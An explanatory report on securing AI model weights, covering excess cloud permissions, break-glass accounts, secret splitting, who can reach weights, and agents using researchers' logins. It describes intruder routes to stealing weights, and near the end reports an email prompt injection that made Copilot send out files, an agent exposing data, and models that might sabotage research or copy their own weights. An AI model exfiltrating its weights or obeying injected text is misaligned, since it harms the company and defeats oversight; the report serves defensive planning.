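Estimates of standing privilege differ even more than usage shares. Microsoft's figure of "more than half" is much higher than those from the monitoring company Datadog, which reported in 2024 that over 18% of virtual machines on AWS and 33% on Google's cloud had sensitive permissions. Datadog counted machines instead of all identities and used a narrower definition. BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* cites data from the security company Veza showing that only 0.1% of users were explicitly labeled "privileged", although 34% of all permissions allowed data deletion. A count of standing privilege based on such labels will miss most of the dangerous accounts.

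Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities and 37% of human ones had critical excessive permissions. It also reports that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, an AWS service for building and running AI models, were inactive. An intruder in the AI part of a company's cloud could take over such a role without interrupting anyone's work.

Surveys are weaker evidence because they record what people believe about their systems. CyberArk, which sells privileged access products, surveyed 500 American practitioners, and 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. Only 1% said they had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model. TechRadar reported a CloudEagle survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs, in which 15% said they used just-in-time access throughout the company. The gap between 1% and 15% probably comes mostly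 from the wording, since "fully implemented" is a strict standard, but executives may also know less than practitioners about the exceptions.

Counts of control paths are the closest figures to the reach count, but they measure something different. Microsoft found an average of 351 attack paths per organization in 2023. That average is misleading because 42% of organizations had none and 7% had more than 1,000. Many paths can also share one connection, such as the help desk's password right in the earlier domain controller example. In addition, 84% of the paths began with a system exposed to the internet, so the figure is of little use for judging what an intruder could do from an employee's laptop.

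### Why privilege accumulates

When people change jobs within a company, they gain the permissions the new job needs, but nobody has an urgent reason to remove the old ones. Suppose an engineer has four jobs in turn, each needing 30 permissions, of which 10 are common to all four jobs and 20 are unique to that job. She ends up with 10 + 4 × 20 = 90 permissions but needs only 30. If her manager sets up a new colleague's account by copying hers, the colleague starts with all 90.

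Programs get copied permissions too. In the academic sample, 89% of applications used a single set of permissions for all their functions. One task-management program had five functions with the same six permissions, though each function needed only one, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them. Another application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called, possibly left over from a feature the developers had planned or removed.

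Personnel systems record when employees leave, but 48% of the executives in the CloudEagle survey said that former staff still had access, and Veza (2025) found that 8% of accounts had no owner in personnel records. Machine identities have no leaving date and, as Microsoft explains, gradually fall out of use. Microsoft adds that removing their credentials can have unexpected effects if developers have written them into code.

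Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found keys more than three years old on 30% of the AWS user accounts that still had an active key, up from 20% in 2023. The sample consists of Datadog's customers, and the percentages may exaggerate the trend because they cover only accounts that still have active keys. More companies now use single sign-on for everyone who needs the AWS console, so the remaining accounts with keys may increasingly be neglected ones.

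Cloud providers can also add privilege without the customer doing anything. A wildcard permission automatically covers new actions the provider introduces, and Microsoft's count of possible permissions rose from 40,000 to 51,000 in a year. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, in December 2021 AWS mistakenly allowed a role that its support staff use to read stored files, when it had intended the role only to view information about them.

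Unnecessary permissions probably stay in place mainly because administrators are afraid to remove them. An administrator who removes the wrong one may stop a service that day, and colleagues will know who did it. Leaving a permission in place usually has no visible effect for years. Oso says that organizations deliberately give workers broad access to avoid blocking their work, which is reasonable in each case but adds up to a large risk.

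### Removing permissions automatically

Software can take over some of these decisions. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer shows when an identity last used its access and can generate new permissions from recent activity. The administrator then replaces the old permissions with these. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the tool regularly but warns that the generated permissions may be too strict.

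Some evidence suggests that cleanup works. Microsoft reported that the share of inactive machine identities among its customers fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and it credited its permissions tool for the drop. But Microsoft didn't compare these customers with companies that lacked the tool. The share would also have fallen if customers had created many new, active identities and deleted none.

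Automated removal works badly for powers that people rarely need. If someone needs a power at random times, on average r times a year, the chance that a log covering w years contains no use of it is:

P = e^(−rw)

If a permission is needed once a year on average, such as for restoring a particular database, a 90-day log would show no use 78% of the time, so the software would probably remove it. A full year of logs would still show no use 37% of the time. The company would need three years of logs to reduce that chance to 5%, and an unnecessary permission could then remain for three years before the software removed it.

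Rarely used permissions often matter most in a crisis. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the example of recovering from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to a security product crashed Windows computers around the world. An administrator may have needed permissions that day that did not appear in the previous 90 days of logs. A company can keep a list of such permissions, each with a named owner, and make them available on request instead of deleting them. It can switch off other unused permissions for a few months before deleting them, so that it can quickly undo a mistake.

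A program's logs are incomplete in a similar way, because they don't cover code that hasn't run. Source code analysis can cover that code, but it can miss some requests. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested reduced permissions on several applications, one function broke because their analysis had missed a request made through a third-party library. A company can reduce both kinds of error by removing a permission only if the code doesn't appear to need it and the logs show no use of it.

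Usage logs also can't show whether a use was legitimate. If an intruder tries a forgotten permission, the software will treat it as active and keep it. It would also keep Ben's and Chloe's dangerous rights in the example, because both used them for ordinary work. Automated removal therefore works well for idle accounts and unused wildcards, but someone still has to examine the permissions people use every day.

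### Counting who can reach the weights

For model weights, the most useful measure is a reach count that covers every copy. Besides the copy that serves customers, a company may have checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved during training, and backups of both. A thief needs only one usable copy. If R(c) is the set of people, services and agents with a path to copy c, the company should report the size of the union of these sets:

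N = |R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ)|

Suppose 20 identities can reach the copy of the weights that serves customers, 60 can reach the checkpoints and 15 can reach the backups. If 10 identities can reach both the serving copy and the checkpoints, and there is no other overlap, then 20 + 60 + 15 − 10 = 85 identities can reach at least one of the three. A company that counted only access to the serving copy would report 20.

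The count has to include eligible accounts and everyone with an indirect path like Ben's or Chloe's. RAND recommends numerical caps on access to weights. A company that counts only the names on the storage system's permission list could meet such a cap even if many more people could reach the weights.

AI agents are easy to miscount. An agent working under an engineer's account doesn't appear as a separate identity, and hundreds of agents sharing one service account appear as a single entry. The company still has to find everyone who can give those agents instructions.

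It also helps to report how many of the identities could copy the weights without anyone else's involvement. Requiring a second person to approve every copy could reduce this number to zero, but it leaves the total unchanged because the same people can still take part.

The count will be too low if the company doesn't know about every copy. An engineer may have put a checkpoint on a test server a year ago, and everyone who administers that server can reach it. A search for unusually large files should find many forgotten copies, but it could miss one that somebody compressed or split into small pieces.

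## Break-glass accounts for emergencies

A break-glass account is an emergency account that bypasses the normal access checks when they fail. Companies keep such accounts because the people who repair a login system normally have to log in first. The accounts have permanent, powerful access but are rarely used, so they can look like obvious candidates for deletion in a usage log.

### How companies get locked out

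Microsoft lists several ways a company can lose control of its cloud tenant. If administrators confirm their logins by phone and the phone network fails, they can't complete the second factor, so they can't activate the role that would let them change the login rules. A company that sends its users to its own login server can lose access if that server goes down. The last person with the top administrative role could also leave. Microsoft's cloud service blocks deletion of the last such account, but it can't stop someone from deleting or disabling that account in the company's own directory. The list also includes the approval deadlock described earlier, in which every administrator is eligible but nobody is active to approve a request.

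Facebook had a lockout in October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command that disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then became unreachable from the internet.

According to Facebook's account, its engineers couldn't get into the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many repair tools had stopped working because they also relied on the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down because the sites were hard to enter and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook still considered the security worthwhile despite the slower recovery, because it protected the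 company every day and such outages are rare.

Emergency access helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Microsoft therefore tells companies to keep emergency access to the cloud separate from emergency access to their own servers, so that neither depends on the other.

### The usual design

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud and hold the Global Administrator role permanently. They should use a different login method from the other administrators, such as a hardware key if the others use a phone app. The organization should keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate places. The credentials must not expire, and automated cleanup must not remove them.

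Break-glass accounts are normally not assigned to a particular person, so they still work after someone leaves. Microsoft also allows each administrator to have a personal emergency account. This makes it clearer who did what and lets people work remotely, but it increases the number of powerful accounts an intruder could steal.

The company exempts these accounts from any Conditional Access policy that could block them. A rule that requires a compliant device, for instance, could lock everyone out if the service that checks devices fails. Microsoft suggests putting the accounts in a dedicated group and excluding that group from the policies. Anyone who can add members to the group can exempt any account, so those people belong in Tier 0.

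Microsoft tells people to use these accounts only from a designated secure workstation, such as a PAW. But its PAW deployment instructions exempt the emergency group from the policy that forces administrators to use PAWs. The exemption makes sense because a fault in that policy could otherwise block the emergency login too. However, it means that only procedure enforces the workstation rule for these accounts, so a thief with a working credential could log in from any computer.

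Every login to a break-glass account should set off an alert. In Microsoft's example, a rule sends emails and texts at the highest severity if anyone signs in to an emergency account. Testing two accounts every 90 days produces about eight expected logins a year, few enough for investigators to look into each one. They decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check what the account did. The messages may not arrive during an outage, and an account this powerful can probably switch off the alert. The company should therefore keep the login records where the account can't access them, as with just-in-time access.

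During each drill, staff check that they can sign in and perform an administrative task. They also update the list of people allowed to use the accounts and check that no personal phones are registered to the accounts. The company repeats these checks when its IT staff change. It also changes the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows one leaves. If the login needs a connected device, it should have two network paths that are unlikely to fail together, such as office Wi-Fi and a mobile network.

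### The second factor is now mandatory

Companies often exempted at least one emergency account from multifactor authentication, in case the second factor failed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* still recommends this, along with strong random passwords that staff can retrieve only when several people authorize it. The exemption no longer works for the main administrative tools on Microsoft's public cloud.

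Microsoft began requiring a second factor for its administrative websites in October 2024, and the requirement for the Azure portal covered every tenant by March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. A second phase began in October 2025 and covers command-line tools and other programs that manage Azure resources. Customers with complex systems could postpone it until July 2026, but nobody can opt out, and Microsoft ignores any exemptions in a company's own policies. The requirement includes emergency accounts because a thief could do as much damage with them as with any others. Microsoft doesn't currently enforce it in its separate cloud for the US government.

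A hardware key or a certificate satisfies the requirement without a phone network, so the change takes little work for a well-prepared company. A company whose emergency plan is still a password in an envelope may discover during an outage that the password is no longer enough to log in. Microsoft's support staff can temporarily lift the second phase, but only a Global Administrator can request this, so it is little help when no Global Administrator can log in.

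In the command-line tools, the requirement covers creating, changing and deleting things but not reading them, and this gap matters for theft. If an emergency account still has a password and the company exempts it from its own login policies, someone with the password alone may be able to read settings through those tools. The company therefore has to guard that password as carefully as the hardware key.

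### Why a state intruder wants these accounts

In the just-in-time example, an intruder had to wait an average of 2.5 working days for an administrator to elevate. An intruder with access to a break-glass account doesn't have to wait, because its privileges are always active. The exemptions also remove the device check. People rarely use the account, so they may not notice a missing key until the next drill, up to 90 days later. If several people share the account, its login records also don't show who used it.

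Emergency access often extends beyond one or two accounts whose credentials are kept in a safe. Experts told RAND that certain people may be able to bypass a company's multiple layers of access control and encryption, in some cases with access to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND's examples are people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement, who may have this access for administration or compliance as well as emergencies. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because it avoids many defences at once and often leads to material that is hard to reach any other way. RAND added that some of these departments know little about technology and are more vulnerable to attack.

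RAND doesn't say how many companies have such arrangements. Lawyers open documents from strangers as part of their job, usually on an ordinary laptop. If a lawyer can obtain the decryption keys for a model's weights, that laptop needs the same protection as a directory administrator's workstation. It would be easier to remove the lawyer's access to the keys than to protect the laptop that well.

Because break-glass accounts are rarely used, any unexpected login is suspicious, which should help defenders. Microsoft advises companies to warn their monitoring staff before a drill so that they don't treat it as an attack, but an intruder who knows the schedule could log in during the drill and hope that the staff ignore the alert. Telling the staff the exact time, account and workstation in advance would make this harder.

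An intruder can also create the emergency. RAND warns that attackers may disrupt an important service because they expect staff to bypass defences in their hurry to restore it, for example by connecting debugging equipment to an isolated system. The disruption would give staff a legitimate reason to open the safe and log in with a break-glass account, and an intruder on the computer they used could then take over the session. A company should therefore keep a working PAW near the safe, because people in a hurry will otherwise use whatever computer is available.

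Code review systems can also have an emergency route, such as a "force submit" feature that lets an engineer skip the second-person approval otherwise required for every change when something urgent breaks. RAND considers it critical, from SL3 upwards, that nobody can bypass approval for security-relevant code, whether through such a feature, by editing the files directly or by exploiting a known flaw. Otherwise one engineer, or an intruder using that engineer's account, could rewrite the code that protects the weights.

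The company still needs a way to fix its code at 3 a.m. It can keep two approvers on call, or let one engineer restore an earlier version that two people already approved. The second option is faster, but the company has to block old versions with known security flaws, or an intruder could restore one.

### How an exception becomes routine

Hospitals have long experience with emergency access because a doctor may suddenly need the record of a patient the system doesn't link to them. A doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that access to information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis.

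Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. The hospital assigned normal access by role and allowed exceptions so that staff could reach other records when they needed them. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

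The hospital couldn't realistically search the log for misuse either. Røstad and Edsberg found that the log was too large and that staff had often given a standard reason or one that explained nothing. Alerting on every use would have helped little there, since most alerts would have been about ordinary work.

Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, later found similar neglect in four hospital trusts. Staff could see health information they didn't need for their work, and the trusts didn't systematically check who had access to patient records. In two of the trusts, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so logs would not have reliably shown who had used the system.

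A hospital is an imperfect comparison for an AI company because doctors meet unexpected patients every day, whereas the login service should rarely fail. But engineers who wait an hour for approval of routine work have the same incentive to use any override they have. The company can watch for this by counting every emergency use outside drills. If people keep giving the same reason, it should create a normal permission for that task so that they no longer need the override. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons in the hospital's log in this way.

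### Splitting the secret

A company can also divide an emergency secret so that no single person holds it. In a k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a share and any k of them can rebuild the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial of degree k − 1 and gives each holder one point on the curve.

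Suppose the secret is 42 and the company wants a 3-of-5 scheme. It picks two other coefficients at random, for example:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x²

The five shares are the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can calculate f(0), which is the secret. The first three holders would compute 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Real systems use the remainders after division by a large prime number, because with ordinary whole numbers two shares would reveal a little about the secret.

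If a thief obtains each share independently with probability p, the chance of getting at least three of the five is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.1, this is about 0.9%. If p is instead the probability that the company can reach each holder, the same formula gives the chance that it can rebuild the secret, which is about 99.1% at p = 0.9. The table uses the same two probabilities for other arrangements, counting a full credential in a safe as one share.

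| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One full credential in one safe | 10% | 90% |
| A full credential in each of two safes (1 of 2) | 19% | 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Microsoft's two accounts in two safes correspond to the second row, if whoever opens a safe can use what is inside. The second account makes a lockout much less likely but almost doubles the chance of theft. A 3-of-5 scheme makes both less likely, but three people have to respond instead of one.

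These figures hold only if each share's risk of theft is independent of the others. If two of the five holders keep their shares on the same device, a thief who breaks into it gets both, and the overall chance of theft rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. It's worse if one service manages all five holders' laptops. If an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over that service and can then read every share, the chance of theft becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times the original figure.

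Recovery can fail for the same reason. If all five holders keep their shares in a password manager that relies on the company's login service, nobody can rebuild the secret when that service is down. Keeping the shares on paper or on separate offline devices avoids this, provided the holders also have one another's phone numbers outside the company's systems.

A hardware key is harder to split because manufacturers design it so that nobody can copy out the secret inside. The company can instead split the PIN that unlocks the key, or the combination of the safe. One team could also keep the key while another keeps the PIN.

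The scheme protects the secret only until the holders rebuild it. The whole secret is then on the computer they used, where any intruder can read it, so the holders should use a PAW and replace the secret after every use, including drills. They also need to replace it when a holder leaves, because that person's old share still works with the others. Once the secret is rebuilt, one person could use it for any purpose, so the most sensitive actions still need multi-party authorization.

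### Repairing a service without reading the weights

An emergency account usually has every permission because nobody can predict what will break. But a company can separate permission to repair or stop a service from permission to read the model weights. The table lists some likely emergencies and what responders would need in each.

| Emergency | What the responder does | Does a person need to read the weights? |
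|---|---|---|
| The login or approval system fails | Changes its settings | No |
| An intruder is copying files, or a model is causing harm | Stops the service or cuts its connection | No |
| The servers running a model crash | Restarts them, and the service loads the weights under its own identity | No |
| The main storage fails | Switches to an encrypted backup | No, if the servers can decrypt it without giving anyone the key |
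| A weight file seems damaged | Compares its hash with the recorded one and replaces the file | No |
| The system holding the decryption keys fails | Rebuilds the keys from shares | No, but anyone with the keys and a copy of the file could |
| A court or the police demand access | Checks the request and arranges access | Possibly, but there should be time for normal approval |

It's hard to think of an emergency in which someone has to read a whole model within minutes. Researchers may want to examine a model that has behaved dangerously, but the company can stop it first and let them examine it under the normal access rules. A delay might cost the company some revenue, whereas a stolen copy is a permanent loss. In a hospital, delay is often the greater risk, since a doctor who can't open a record may harm the patient.

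The login repair in the first row is the hardest to separate from reading the weights, because whoever repairs the login system can usually change who has access to what. That includes the weights if their storage relies on the same directory. To keep the two separate, the company can store the decryption keys in a system that the directory doesn't control, with its own emergency procedure and different people holding the shares. The company could then open the first safe to restore logins without exposing the weights.

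RAND's recommendations for SL3 support this separation. Under them, nobody should have persistent access to the weights, which rules out a permanently active emergency account that can read them. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must also approve each full copy, even when the company is setting up a new data centre. That could delay recovery after a disaster if the executive is unreachable. A company can avoid the delay by approving an encrypted backup at a second site in advance, though it then has one more copy to protect.

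Many more people, perhaps every engineer on call, can have the power to stop a service, because misusing it causes an outage rather than a theft. But an intruder could stop a service to create an emergency, so a shutdown should never automatically relax any other check.

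## Which people and systems at an AI laboratory can reach the weights

Many people and programs may have a way to reach the weights, including an on-call engineer who can restart a crashed model without reading its weights. Some can read the weights directly. Others can run code that reads them, or can grant themselves either permission.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, lists four kinds of work for which a system needs direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the trained model), fine-tuning (training it further for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how it produces its answers). The person who starts this work usually needs only the results.

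### The life of a checkpoint

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on several thousand accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the calculation, in a data centre it rents from a cloud provider. The training program spreads the weights across the accelerators' memory and saves a checkpoint to storage every few hours. The program runs under a service account that can read and write checkpoints.

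The researchers who start a training run don't need the training account's credentials to reach the weights, because their code already runs with that account's permissions. So does the code of anyone who can change the training program or a library it uses. Administrators of the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, may be able to start their own job under the training account. Cluster administrators, who have full control of the machines, can copy the account's credentials or read the weights from memory.

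The checkpoint is encrypted in storage. A storage administrator can copy the file but needs a key manager to permit decryption, and the key manager can't open the storage, so neither can steal the weights alone. But an identity administrator who can join both groups can steal them, so dividing the work between two teams helps only if no single account controls both teams' access.

Evaluators usually send the model questions and score its answers, which they could do through the same interface customers use. A new checkpoint may not be available through that interface yet, so the evaluation program loads the weights file itself. Anyone who can add a test to that program can then run code on the machine that holds the weights. If the test comes from a public repository, the repository's maintainers can do this too.

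Fine-tuning reads a whole checkpoint and often writes another. If ten teams each run five experiments and save each one at three points, they create another 150 full copies. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which is much less useful to a thief who doesn't have the original weights.

To serve the model, the laboratory loads the weights into machines in several data centres. It may first round the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which can shrink the file to half or a quarter of its original size. A thief could copy the smaller file faster, and the model would still work. On-call engineers who can log in to these machines may be able to read their memory. A crash can also write part of the memory to disk, where the engineers who investigate crashes can open it.

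The build pipeline turns source code into the program that the machines run. After reviewers approve the source code, the pipeline's maintainers can insert an instruction that copies the weights, and the reviewers would never see it.

A backup system keeps its own list of people who can restore files, which may differ from the storage system's list. An administrator who restores a checkpoint to a new location creates another copy with that location's permissions.

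### The hardware underneath

Firmware, the software built into a machine's components, runs beneath the operating system. Someone who can replace it may be able to read memory without logging in. Data-centre staff can attach a device to a machine or remove a disk. The cloud provider's engineers control the hosts and may also control the keys.

Confidential computing is meant to remove some of these people from the control graph. Thiergart and colleagues describe a design in which the weights arrive encrypted and the accelerator decrypts them only inside itself, so even an administrator with full control of the host can't read them. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attacks.

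RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Even a perfect version would leave the weights exposed to the people who decide which code the accelerator runs, because they could approve a program that reads the weights and sends them out. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to get data out.

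### Roles, tiers and controls

The table applies Microsoft's original tiers, which are based on control of the directory and the servers. The last column lists the security control that best fits each role's route to the weights.

| Role | Power over the weights | Tier | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and cloud administrators | Can grant themselves or anyone else access | 0 | PAW, just-in-time access, and a second person's approval for any change to weight permissions |
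| Key managers | Can permit decryption | 1, or 0 if the same keys protect the directory | Separate staff from identity and storage, with two people for each new permission |
| Storage and backup administrators | Can copy or restore the files | 1 | Access to encrypted files only |
| Cluster administrators | Can read memory or take a job's credentials | 1 | No logins while weights are loaded, and confidential computing where it works |
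| Scheduler administrators | Can start a job under an account that reads weights | 1 | A check, outside the scheduler, that the account runs only approved programs |
| Build-pipeline maintainers | Can change the program that loads the weights | 1, or 0 if the pipeline also builds identity software | Signed builds that a second, independent system reproduces |
| Firmware and data-centre staff | Can get beneath the operating system | The tier of the machines they handle | Signed firmware, and work in pairs |
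| Cloud provider staff | Control the hosts, and perhaps the keys | Outside the company's tiers | Keys that the provider can't use, and confidential computing |
| On-call engineers | Can log in to serving machines | 1 | Commands that only stop, restart or replace a service |
| Researchers | Can run code that loads a checkpoint | 2 | An interface that returns results instead of weights |
| Training and serving accounts | Read the weights directly | 1 | Use only by approved programs on named machines, with no human login |
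| AI agents | Whatever the account they use can do | The tier of that account | Their own identities, with permissions limited to one task |

One person can hold several of these roles. At a small laboratory, the engineer who runs the cluster may also maintain the build pipeline and be on call every other week. The laboratory then has to base that engineer's protections on the combined access, which may be greater than the access any one role provides.

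### Control and value come apart

Tiers are based on administrative control, so an administrator of the office print servers is correctly placed in Tier 1, and a researcher who can load the newest checkpoint but administers nothing is in Tier 2. Misuse of the researcher's access would still do more harm, because the loss of the checkpoint would be permanent, while losing the print servers would be a nuisance.

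Wrongly placing a researcher's laptop in Tier 2 allows the help desk to administer it and sign in to it with the same accounts it uses on every other laptop. An intruder who steals one of those accounts from another employee's computer can then take over the researcher's laptop and run code that reads the weights, without touching the directory or breaking a tier rule.

Ranking systems by tier suits companies that can recover from the loss of any one file. Microsoft's newer model, which divides systems into planes, doesn't remove the problem for companies that can't recover from such a loss. Separating the planes mostly protects data from stolen administrator accounts, but a researcher with legitimate access is already in the workload plane, which also holds the weights.

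### Placing weight readers in Tier 0

One solution is to add the weights to S, the core set that the company uses to determine Tier 0. Everyone with a path to any copy of the weights is then in Tier 0, along with the directory's administrators. The help desk can no longer administer researchers' computers, and researchers have to use a privileged access workstation (PAW) to read the weights. Tier 0 status also fits the damage that a theft of the weights would do.

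Adding researchers to Tier 0 would better protect the weights but put the directory at greater risk, because the tier rules don't require separation within a tier. A directory administrator, who is also in Tier 0, could sign in to a researcher's machine, where a malicious code package could steal the administrator's credentials.

Suppose 10 directory administrators and 200 researchers each have one workstation, with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. If only the administrators' workstations are in Tier 0, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one Tier 0 workstation is 9.6%. Adding the researchers' workstations raises it to 1 − 0.99²¹⁰, or 88%. A compromised researcher's workstation doesn't automatically give the intruder the directory, but it puts the intruder inside Tier 0, where the rules treat everyone as trustworthy.

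The rule that Tier 0 machines run only reviewed programs also doesn't suit researchers. Relaxing it for 200 people weakens Tier 0 for the 10 who need it most, but keeping it slows researchers down or leads them to look for ways around it. This approach works best where very few people read the weights, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether a laboratory could reduce the number that far.

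### A separate data tier

The laboratory could instead put the weights, and everyone who can read them, in a data tier beside the ordinary ones. Each account and machine then needs two levels, c for how much it controls and d for how sensitive the data it can read is. Here a higher number means more power or more sensitive data. An account with levels (c, d) may log on to a machine with levels (c′, d′) only if:

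c′ ≥ c and d′ ≥ d

In this example, a directory administrator and her privileged access workstation have levels (2, 0), and a researcher and the workstation he uses for the weights have levels (0, 1). Neither may log on to the other's machine or to an office laptop at (0, 0). A malicious package on the research workstation can't steal the administrator's credentials, because she never signs in there.

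This assumes that the directory administrator can't read the weights. If the directory controls permissions for the weights' storage and keys, she can grant herself access, so her real levels are (2, 1). Keeping the keys in a system that the directory doesn't control, as with emergency access, separates the two groups. Otherwise, the data tier still keeps researchers away from the directory, but the directory's administrators can reach the weights.

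A data tier makes support harder. When the research workstation breaks, neither the help desk nor the directory administrator may sign in to fix it, so the laboratory needs support staff who work only in that tier. Someone who works in the data tier and all three ordinary tiers needs another account in addition to the four that Loder counted.

Shared services are a bigger problem. A laboratory may use one scheduler, one build pipeline and one device-management service for everything, so each has a path to both the weights and less sensitive systems. The laboratory then has to run a separate copy of each service for the data tier or protect the shared one as strictly as the most sensitive system it controls. Running a second scheduler also makes it harder to lend idle accelerators to other work.

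Results also have to leave the data tier. A researcher needs to put a graph in a document for colleagues without weight access, and any route that carries graphs out could also carry out pieces of the weights. The ordinary tiers don't have this problem because they restrict credentials and control, not the movement of data.

The data tier seems the better choice for a laboratory where more than a few dozen people can read the weights, because it gives researchers strong protection without making the directory's security depend on them. Identity administrators stay in Tier 0. The people who run the scheduler, build pipeline and machines for weight jobs move into the data tier, at a higher control level than the researchers.

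### An interpretability researcher's notebook

An interpretability researcher studies a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. She works in a notebook, a document where she writes and runs code in small pieces. The notebook opens in her laptop's browser, but its code runs on a server that has loaded the model. On the same laptop, she reads email and installs code packages that strangers published.

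An intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop through an email attachment can use an open notebook with access to the weights to copy them elsewhere with one line of code. The server accepts the command because it comes from the researcher's session. The intruder doesn't need another account, so defenders have no lateral movement to detect.

Giving her a PAW for the notebook and a separate laptop for email closes that path, but she also installs the outside packages on the server, where they run in the program that holds the weights. If the server has any connection to the outside, a package's author can write it to send the weights out without going through her laptop.

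She needs much less access than she has. A service could load the weights, run the texts she chooses and return activations from the layers she names. RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying for all authorized users at SL3 and above, and points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders posing as them. With such a service, an intruder on her laptop could request activations but couldn't simply copy the weights file.

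The service has to limit which operations it accepts, because if it ran any code she sent, it would give her the same access to the weights as the notebook. Some experiments change activations midway through the calculation or study the weights themselves, so she would sometimes need a new operation. A colleague would have to review it before the service could run it. Thiergart and colleagues would go further and ban interactive coding wherever a program can reach the weights directly.

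Activations can also reveal weights. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices, that turn one list of numbers into another. If x is the list that enters a matrix W and y is the list that comes out, then:

y = Wx

Someone who sees enough of a weight matrix's inputs and matching outputs can solve for the matrix. If it takes in 20,000 numbers, 20,000 sufficiently different inputs are enough in principle. At two bytes per number, a square matrix would take up 800 megabytes and the input-output pairs 1.6 gigabytes, so a thief would have to export about twice as much data as by copying the matrix directly. A service that returns only the output of whole layers makes the calculation harder, though probably not impossible.

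This gives the laboratory a reason to limit how much data leaves the service, but legitimate requests can be large too. Suppose a model has about a terabyte of weights and 100 layers, each producing 20,000 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per activation, that is 4 megabytes per token, so exporting the activations for 250,000 tokens, about two novels, would also take a terabyte. Exporting them from a single layer would take 10 gigabytes. She can avoid most of these exports by analysing the activations on the server and exporting only the results.

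With a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, an intruder using the matrix method would need about 100 days to export 2 terabytes. A state can wait that long, so the limit only gives someone time to notice that the same account exports the maximum every day. The limit must also apply to the team's combined exports, or an intruder with five researchers' accounts could finish in 20 days.

The researcher's laptop will still hold notes, graphs and analysis code, which may reveal how the laboratory builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a company can't lock such knowledge away like a weight file, because it is spread over researchers' drives, chats and memories. They consider it reasonable to aim for level 4 for the weights and only level 2 for research techniques. The researcher could then keep her notes on a fairly ordinary laptop, provided nothing on it can reach the weights.

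### Agents that borrow a researcher's powers

Researchers now delegate much of this work to AI agents, programs that use a model to plan a task and run commands to carry it out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday in mid-August. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the October figure at 5.7 per researcher per day. By then, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least 16.

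The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a researcher's login. The agent then has her access to the weights, even if she asked it only to fix a graph. The Free Press Journal notes that agents also start other agents, which may get the same login.

Borrowed logins also make the records less useful, because every action appears under the researcher's name and investigators can't easily tell her work from an agent's or an intruder's. An average researcher's agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, enough to keep almost two agents busy around the clock, so activity from her account at 3 a.m. would no longer look suspicious.

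An agent also adds new ways into the control graph, because it can treat text it reads as instructions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker instruct the agent by email to send out a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. If the interpretability researcher's agent reads her email and can also run her notebook, anyone who can email her may have a path to the weights.

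Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In March 2026, an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model as a distinct insider threat if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company.

### Why people can't approve every action

Multi-party authorization works for administrators because they make few sensitive requests, but agents make far more decisions. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, about 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and the company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month.

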